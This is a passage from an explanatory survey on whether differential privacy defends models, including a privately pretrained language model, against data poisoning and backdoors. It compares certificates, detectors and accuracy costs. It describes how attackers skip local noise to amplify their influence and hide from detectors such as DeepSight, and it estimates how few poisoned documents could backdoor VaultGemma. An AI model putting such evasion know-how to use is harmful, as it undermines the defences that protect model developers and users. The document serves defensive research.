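When the attackers in the second experiment skipped the noise but the honest clients added it, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. Accuracy on the main task also fell, dropping from about 96% to 76% on the digits when 30 of the 100 clients were attackers.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, explain why local privacy is vulnerable in general. If every honest message is almost independent of the sender's data, the server has to give small differences between messages a lot of weight. A client that sends its message without randomizing it then has much more influence on the result than an honest one.

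For example, suppose 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no survey question, and half would truthfully say yes. To protect their privacy, each reports the true answer with probability 55% and the opposite with probability 45%, which gives an ε of about 0.2. On average, this shrinks any difference from an even split to a tenth of its size, so the server multiplies the reported difference by ten.

Suppose 100 of the people, or 1%, are malicious. If they lie about their answers but randomize as instructed, they raise the server's estimate from 50% to 50.5%. If they skip the randomization and all report "yes", they raise the share of "yes" reports to 50.5%. The server turns that share into an estimate of 55%, so their influence is ten times as large.

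Cheu and colleagues prove that no protocol in which each person sends a single message can prevent malicious messages from doing more damage than false data. For averages, including averages of gradients, the damage can be greater by a factor of roughly 1/ε. For estimates of how often people use each of d words, the factor is about √d/ε. With 10,000 words and ε = 1, about 1% of users could make the estimates useless, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The theorems do not directly cover training over many rounds, but each round needs an estimate of an average.

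Clipping by the server helps less when clients add noise to their own updates. Suppose a model has a million parameters, an honest update has length 1, and the client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate. The noise then has a length of about 10. If the server clips at 1, it discards most of the honest signal, but if it clips at 10, an attacker who adds no noise can send an update ten times as long as an honest one was before noise. Cheu and colleagues found that protocols with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how easily attackers manipulate them, so some of this vulnerability is avoidable.

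Two recommended safeguards are checking that clients actually run the randomization, for instance with software attestation, and using cryptography to get the effect of centrally added noise without a trusted server.

Local noise can also hide attackers from defences that look for unusual updates. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares attackers who add the required noise with attackers who skip it. In each round, 30 clients trained a digit classifier with DP-SGD at ε = 5. The table shows backdoor success with and without DeepSight, one of six detection methods in the study.

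| Malicious clients per round | Add noise, no detector | Add noise, DeepSight | Skip noise, no detector | Skip noise, DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 88.9% | 68.2% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 75.7% | 99.9% | 57.9% |
| 6 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 99.95% | 10.7% |

Noise weakened the attack when there were two malicious clients but had almost no effect when there were six. It also made the detector DeepSight nearly useless, because DeepSight could not distinguish malicious updates from honest ones. It detected attackers who did not add noise much more easily, especially when there were more of them. With six such attackers, DeepSight kept only 4% of their updates and all of the honest ones.

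Another detector, Krum, failed in the opposite way, keeping 98% of the noise-free malicious updates and only 42% of the honest ones. Krum discards the updates furthest from the others, and the noise in the honest updates probably spread them further apart.

Li and colleagues then built a coordinated attack that was strong and hard to detect. With 20% of clients malicious, it succeeded 90.3% of the time on average across four datasets and the six detectors. They set ε to 5 for digits and tweets and to 20 for the harder image tasks. Every countermeasure they tried reduced accuracy or privacy. These results apply to noise that clients add, and they do not weaken a user-level guarantee from a server that clips and adds noise itself, because that guarantee holds for any update a client might send.

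### A certificate for small triggers

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gave the first certificate against backdoors in federated learning. The server averages the updates, clips the model's whole parameter vector to length ρ, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ before the next round. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and classifies each input by a vote among them. The defender therefore has to train only one model.

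The proof has two parts. The first bounds how far an attack can move the distribution of noisy models, and the second shows that a vote with a clear enough majority survives a shift of that size. For R equally strong attackers, the largest trigger that the certificate covers has length

RAD = σ·√(m/(2Π)) / (L·R·a).

Here m = −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²) measures how far the winning class, with vote share p_A, leads the runner-up, with vote share p_B. L limits how much the gradient can change when an example changes. The strength a of one attacker is the product of its weight in the average, the factor by which it scales its update, its number of local training steps, its learning rate and the poisoned share of its data. Π is the product of 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1 over all rounds after the attack.

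Each factor is below 1, so under the formula clean training gradually erases a backdoor, and the certificate eventually covers a trigger of any size. In practice this is very slow because the factor is so close to 1. At ρ/σ = 5 it is about 0.9999994, and a million further rounds would enlarge the radius by only a third. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, longer training did not increase the largest certified radius, which they attribute to numerical rounding.

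The radius is small for plausible attacks. Suppose σ = 0.01, ρ = 10, and the vote is 90% to 10%. Suppose also that one attacker among 20 equal clients poisons a tenth of its data, takes ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and scales its update by ten. Without help from later rounds, the certificate covers triggers up to a length of about 0.09. Naseri and colleagues turned a single pixel from black to white, which is a change of length 1.

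The theorem also assumes that the loss is convex and that all attackers act once, in the same round. The defender needs a limit on how much the attackers scale their updates. The experiments used only logistic regression, and their value of L accounts for changes to an example's features but not to its label, although most backdoors change both.

*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a stronger attack. CRFL stopped the attack once the noise was large enough for the certified radius to cover the trigger, but that much noise greatly reduced accuracy.

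### Certificates that count malicious clients

The 2022 paper by Xie, Li and colleagues instead derives certificates from user-level differential privacy. These put no limit on the trigger in the training data or on how the attackers construct their updates, only on the number of malicious clients. Let F_A and F_B be the average confidence of many private models in the top class and the runner-up. Group privacy limits how far k clients can lower F_A and raise F_B, and the top class stays ahead as long as k is below

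K = (1/(2ε)) · ln[(F_A·(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B·(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

The researchers tested this on three two-class tasks: telling 0s from 1s in MNIST, airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, and positive from negative tweets. The first two had 200 clients and the third had 805. On MNIST, they could certify robustness against about four malicious clients, at ε = 0.63 and 97% accuracy.

A smaller ε did not always increase the number of certified clients, because the extra noise also made the models less confident. The best ε was about 0.15 for CIFAR-10 and 0.22 for the tweets. When clients held different mixtures of classes, the models were less accurate and the largest certified number of clients fell.

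Four clients is close to the formula's limit. With so few clients, the researchers set δ to 0.0029. Even if every model were completely certain of the right answer, K would be only 4.5 at this ε and δ. The formula also treats a fall in confidence for one class and a rise for the other as separate, although with two classes they are the same event. Requiring only that confidence in the losing class stay below one half would raise the maximum from four clients to seven.

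These figures use the average confidence of 1,000 trained models as if it were exact. Xie and colleagues also calculated certificates with 99% confidence, which requires a margin of 0.048 on each average. At ε = 0.63, that leaves at most two certified clients, or three with the two-class condition. Training the same federated model 1,000 times would be difficult with real phones. Each run also reuses the clients' data, so certification adds to the total privacy loss. Certifying four clients on CIFAR-10 with 80% confidence brought the total ε to 10.15.

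For comparison, the researchers trained models with example-level privacy on ten clients. On MNIST, at ε of about 0.4, they could certify robustness to up to 12 poisoned examples, compared with about five whole clients under user-level privacy. One client can hold any number of poisoned examples, so the user-level certificate is much stronger at the same ε, but it is harder to achieve without losing accuracy.

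They also extended Ma and colleagues' lower bound on the attacker's cost so that it covers clients. Unlike the certificates for predictions, this bound always improved as ε got smaller. It was close to the measured cost when there were few attackers, but not when there were many. Scaling the malicious updates by 50 or 100 made little difference to the measured cost, because the server clipped them.

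User-level guarantees can cover more clients in a large population. Sun and colleagues consider ten million or more users and 100 to 1,000 clients per round realistic for phones. With ten million phones, 1,000 per round, 2,000 rounds and a noise multiplier of 1, the Gaussian approximation used for centralized training gives μ of about 0.006. If 1% of clean runs would produce a model that suits the attacker, then under this guarantee about 400 malicious phones, or 0.004% of the total, could raise that share to 50%. The attacks on rare inputs used 0.5% to 1% of users, which here would be 50,000 to 100,000 phones.

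## How much accuracy and computation does the protection cost?

A neural network trained privately from scratch is usually much less accurate than an ordinary one, even at ε = 8. Starting from a publicly pretrained model recovers most of the lost accuracy on everyday photographs, but the privacy guarantee then does not cover the pretraining data. Private training also takes far more computation, and a majority-vote certificate multiplies that computation by the number of models in the vote.

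### Where the accuracy goes

Clipping can change the direction of the average gradient. Suppose a model has one parameter, and three examples give it gradients of 1, 1 and −4. Their average is −0.67, so ordinary training increases the parameter. With C = 1, the third gradient becomes −1, the average becomes 0.33, and training decreases the parameter. The defender wants this reversal if the third example is poisoned, but DP-SGD clips the gradient in the same way if the example is clean and the model has not learned it yet, in which case the reversal is an error.

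A larger clipping threshold C reduces the bias from clipping, but it also increases the noise in proportion, which obscures more of the gradients. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) note that many small values of C work about equally well if the developer adjusts the learning rate. They infer that reducing the noise may matter more than reducing the bias.

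The noise on an averaged update has standard deviation σC/B in each coordinate, where B is the batch size. With d parameters, the length of the noise vector is about σC√d/B. Many researchers concluded from this that large networks were unsuited to private training. *DiSK* (2024), which proposes a filter to remove some of the noise, proves a bound on the average squared gradient during training that also grows with d, as √(d·ln(1/δ))/(Nε).

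Large networks have done better in experiments. De and colleagues found that a 40-layer network was more accurate than a 16-layer one on CIFAR-10 at every ε from 2 to 8, and only slightly less accurate at ε = 1. A likely reason is that most of the noise falls in directions that hardly matter. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor, 2026) found that about 6 directions carried most of one layer's gradient before the noise was added, compared with 483 afterward.

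A small ε also limits the number of training steps. μ grows with the square root of the number of steps, so training for longer requires more noise at each step. DP-SGD rules out batch normalization, which most image classifiers rely on. Group normalization can be used instead, because it rescales each image's signals without using other images. In one test at ε = 8, De and colleagues added it to a network that had no normalization, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 50.8% to 66.3%.

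### What larger batches achieve

Larger batches spread the noise over more examples. The next table uses the noise multipliers that Shanmugam and colleagues needed for ε = 4 on CIFAR-10, with a network of about 2.75 million parameters.

| Batch size B | σ | Noise per coordinate, σ/B | Length of the noise, σ√d/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.88 | 0.0034 | 5.7 |
| 1,024 | 1.38 | 0.0013 | 2.2 |
| 4,096 | 2.49 | 0.0006 | 1.0 |

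The last two columns are in units of C. A batch 16 times as large needs a σ only 2.8 times as large for the same ε, so the noise on each update shrinks by a factor of 5.7.

A larger batch reduces the noise more if σ stays the same, but the guarantee weakens. With σ = 3 and eight passes through CIFAR-10, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 cuts the noise per coordinate by a factor of 16 and the certified number of changes from 48 to 12. To keep the number at 48, the developer has to raise σ to 12, and the noise then shrinks by a factor of only 4.

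A short calculation shows what limits the developer. Suppose the clipped clean gradients have an average component of a·C in some useful direction.

1. Over T steps, they push the model by T·a·C in that direction, in units of the learning rate.
2. The noise in that direction adds up to a standard deviation of √T·σC/B.
3. The ratio of push to noise is a·B√T/σ. Under the approximation μ ≈ γ√T/σ, with γ = B/N, this equals a·N·μ.
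4. A vote between two classes withstands about k = Φ⁻¹(p)/μ changes. Multiplying the two gives

(push/noise) · k = Φ⁻¹(p) · a · N.

For a given dataset and majority p, doubling the certified count therefore halves the useful signal relative to the noise, whatever the batch size. The trade-off improves with more data or with data whose gradients are more similar.

Larger batches still help in practice, partly because the approximation fails when σ is small. At σ = 0.88, the true μ is about 43% higher than the approximation, compared with 4% at σ = 2.49. A developer who uses small batches therefore needs more total noise for the same privacy guarantee. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, likewise found that when σ is large enough, the privacy budget depends only on the total amount of noise in training. But De and colleagues saw accuracy keep rising up to batches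 of 16,384, so the calculation probably misses part of the benefit of larger batches, because it treats the gradients as constant.

### Accuracy on standard image benchmarks

De and colleagues combined large batches with several other changes. Group normalization helped most. The next largest gain came from averaging the gradients of many randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image before clipping. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because each image still contributes only one clipped gradient. The table gives their accuracies on test images. JFT-4B is an internal Google collection of four billion labelled images.

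| Dataset | Pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 56.8% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet | None | – | – | – | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 84.4% | 85.6% | 86.0% | 86.7% |

Ordinary training of the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 alone gives over 95% accuracy. The private models therefore make nearly four times as many mistakes at ε = 8 and more than eight times as many at ε = 1. With pretraining on JFT-4B, the loss of accuracy on ImageNet is much smaller. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 88.5%, and private fine-tuning at ε = 0.5 reached 83.8%.

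Progress in training from scratch has since been slow. Another group reached 82.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 shortly after the first version of the paper by De and colleagues. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) cites the 39.2% reached by Sander and colleagues at ε = 8 as the best ImageNet result, and reports slightly lower accuracy for its own method. Shanmugam and colleagues instead credit *DiSK* with the best reported ImageNet result. Their own best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.3% at ε = 4, much higher than their DP-SGD baseline but far below the 73.5% from 2022.

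A reported accuracy can also depend on a weaker definition of privacy. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, but its guarantee protects only the images and treats the labels as public. The guarantee does not limit the influence of changed labels, so it does not cover most simple forms of poisoning.

### Medical images

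Results on CIFAR-10 may be a poor guide to results on data that people want to protect, such as medical images. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) tested private training on EyePACS, a set of 35,126 retinal photographs for diagnosing diabetic eye disease. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) covers chest X-rays, including the UKA-CXR collection. In the table, guessing would score 50 and a perfect model would score 100.

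| Data and starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 8 (EyePACS) or 9 (UKA-CXR) | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS, hand-designed features | 63.7 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| EyePACS, pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| UKA-CXR, random weights | 51.8 | 52.4 | 76.5 |
| UKA-CXR, pretrained on ImageNet | 73.2 | 78.9 | 88.2 |

On UKA-CXR, models trained privately from random weights learned almost nothing, even at ε = 9. Pretraining on everyday photographs helped on both datasets, but at ε = 1 the scores were still about 15 points below those of ordinary training.

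The apparent loss also depends on which non-private model is the baseline. At ε = 8, the pretrained EyePACS model scores less than three points below the same model without privacy, but more than 14 points below the best non-private system, which Mokhtari and colleagues list at 95.1.

They also tried the techniques from the 2022 CIFAR-10 work, one after another. The techniques improved CIFAR-10 accuracy fairly consistently but gave mixed results on medical images. Larger batches, for example, usually helped on a set of 224,316 chest X-rays but not on EyePACS, which is about a sixth of the size. With a fixed number of passes through the data, larger batches left the EyePACS models with too few updates.

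### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) compares a one-billion-parameter Google model pretrained with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2 for each 1,024-token sequence) with two models trained without it. These are Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size, and the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
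| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma used the older training data and methods of Gemma 2, so comparing it with Gemma 3 does not isolate the effect of private training on performance.

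The training run's large batches greatly reduce the noise. With σ = 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 sequences, the noise on each update has a billion coordinates but is only about 4% as long as C. With the same σ and batches of 512, it would be 38 times as long as C.

VaultGemma's ε also understates its resistance to poisoning. The 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so a given sequence has only a 0.004% chance of entering each batch and appears about four times in 100,000 steps. At such a low sampling rate and small σ, ε depends mostly on extremely rare noise draws. For more common outcomes, the many-step limit, with √(e^(1/σ²) − 1) in place of 1/σ, gives a μ of about 0.047. By this approximation, which is not a proof, the guarantee covers about 50 poisoned sequences for an outcome with a 1% chance on clean data. The earlier estimate of seven assumed a Gaussian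 privacy profile.

Fifty sequences amount to only about 19 documents if each document takes up 2.6 sequences, as in the attack by Souly and colleagues. Google's data mixture also repeats some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately under the guarantee. An attacker whose documents fell into the most repeated sources could reach 50 sequences with about three documents.

VaultGemma was the largest open-weight language model pretrained with differential privacy when Google released it. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software used to train VaultGemma, still gives it as the example of private pretraining. Google has also used this software to fine-tune models with several billion parameters, but fine-tuning is much easier than private pretraining.

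### What public pretraining leaves uncovered

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, since the model may already have memorized personal details from its pretraining data. The same problem arises with poisoning, because the group privacy bound compares fine-tuning on poisoned data with fine-tuning on clean data from the same pretrained weights. If those weights contain a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, the attacker's outcome may already have a 99% probability before fine-tuning starts, and the bound places no useful limit on it.

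If the CIFAR-10 model with 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1 has a roughly Gaussian privacy profile, a 99% majority would withstand eight changes to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. It would not provably withstand even one change to the million or so ImageNet photographs used in pretraining, which account for most of what the network learned.

Public pretraining can therefore move the risk to data that is easier to poison. A hospital may know where each of its scans came from, but nobody can check billions of images from the web. One of the pretrained models that Mokhtari and colleagues tested was trained on LAION-2B. An attacker could have replaced images in LAION-400M, a smaller collection of the same kind, by buying expired domains. Mokhtari and colleagues point out that legal, ethical or safety reasons may prevent developers from using large uncurated datasets.

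In the extreme case, a developer uses the public model without training it on any private data. The ε for the private data is then zero, and poisoning that data has no effect. Used this way, the model trained on LAION-2B was close to perfect on CIFAR-10, but it scored 50.7 on EyePACS, about the same as guessing. Public pretraining is least able to replace private data in specialized fields, where the data is often also the most sensitive.

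### Who bears the loss

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for under-represented groups. A model that classified faces by gender was less accurate on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones, and training with DP-SGD instead of ordinary training widened that gap.

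The trade-off between push and noise suggests why. A provable limit on the influence of a few poisoned examples must also apply to a few honest ones. If only m of the N training examples support a pattern, a is at most m/N, so over the whole run those examples can push the model by at most mμ times the standard deviation of the noise. With the CIFAR-10 settings that certify 48 changes, μ is about 0.048, so ten honest images of an unusual kind can push the model by at most about half that standard deviation.

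Clipping adds to the problem. A model usually fits a small group worse than a large one, so the small group's gradients are larger and clipping shrinks them more, as it does with those of mislabelled poisoned examples.

VaultGemma's scores fit this explanation. Its score was about 72% lower than Gemma 3's on TriviaQA, where many answers depend on facts that appear rarely in the training data, but only 6% lower on SIQA, which tests everyday social reasoning. Differences in data and training methods may explain part of this pattern. The tests by Oprea and Jagielski also fit, since the defence reduced accuracy most on the inputs that were easiest to poison. A privately trained model may therefore get unusual inputs wrong even without an attack.

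### Computation

Ordinary training needs only the sum of a batch's gradients, which software can compute without storing each example's gradient. DP-SGD must compute the length of every example's gradient before adding them up. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes about 4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 of its TPU chips. Each chip processed four sequences at a time, and each update combined the gradients from 64 such rounds.

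The large batches require even more computation. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, compared with about 20 per parameter in most of the models that Souly and colleagues trained. Google also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make such large batches computationally feasible.

Google Research's *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification* shows how computation and ε are connected. The researchers raised the batch size on ImageNet from 1,024 to 65,536 and the number of passes from 10 to 640, which kept the number of steps the same but took 64 times as much computation. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%, while ε fell from 980 million to 67,000, which is still too large to give a useful guarantee.

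De and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result with batches of 16,384 images and 32 altered copies of each, so every update required over 500,000 gradients. *DP-MicroAdam* reports four days on 32 H100 processors for the ImageNet run that reached 32.4% accuracy.

Private training also needs careful tuning, because settings that suit ordinary training often work badly. Sander and colleagues derived scaling laws that cut the computation for tuning by a factor of more than 100. Each trial run on the private data also uses some of the privacy budget, and De and colleagues acknowledge that their ε leaves out this use. If poisoned data can influence the choice of settings, the stated ε does not cover all of the attacker's influence.

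Obtaining a certificate from a majority vote requires repeating the whole training run hundreds of times. Repeating the ImageNet run 688 times, the minimum for a 99% majority with 99.9% confidence, would take about 240 years on a single H100. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* argues that this overhead is often manageable because the defender can train the models in parallel before deployment.

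Voting among privately trained models takes a lot of computation even on small datasets. The CIFAR-10 models in that paper make eight passes through the data with 50 altered copies of each image, so a vote of 1,000 models processes as many images as 400,000 ordinary passes. The paper's version of deep partition aggregation trains 100 models for at most 400 passes, each on a hundredth of the data, or at most 400 full passes in total. Both methods can certify about 50 changes at best, but the private vote uses about a thousand times as much computation.

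### Acceptable accuracy and an informative bound

Models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch become reasonably accurate only near ε = 8, where a 99% majority withstands one changed example under a Gaussian profile. Models pretrained on public data have good accuracy at ε = 1 or even 0.5. On ImageNet, ε = 0.5 protects against about 18 changes among more than a million images, but not against changes to the pretraining data. Protecting against 250 poisoned examples requires an ε of about 0.025, a twentieth of the lowest value in these accuracy results.

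More data narrows the gap. If the guarantee has to cover 250 changes to the training data, training on ImageNet's 1.27 million images has about the same ratio of gradient signal to noise as training on CIFAR-10 at an ε slightly under 1, assuming the gradients agree equally well. Models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at that ε reached less than 57% accuracy, and CIFAR-10 is a much easier task than ImageNet.

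The gap is smallest for the largest datasets. To protect against the 660 sequences that 250 poisoned documents would appear in, VaultGemma would need a μ of about 0.0035. With the same batches and number of steps, that requires raising σ from 0.61 to about 3.7. This sixfold increase would lower ε from 2 to about 0.02, because the original σ was in the range where privacy accounting is most wasteful. The length of the noise on each update would still be only about a quarter of C. Google has not reported how accurate a model trained with that much noise would be. The calculation also assumes that each poisoned document enters the training data only once.
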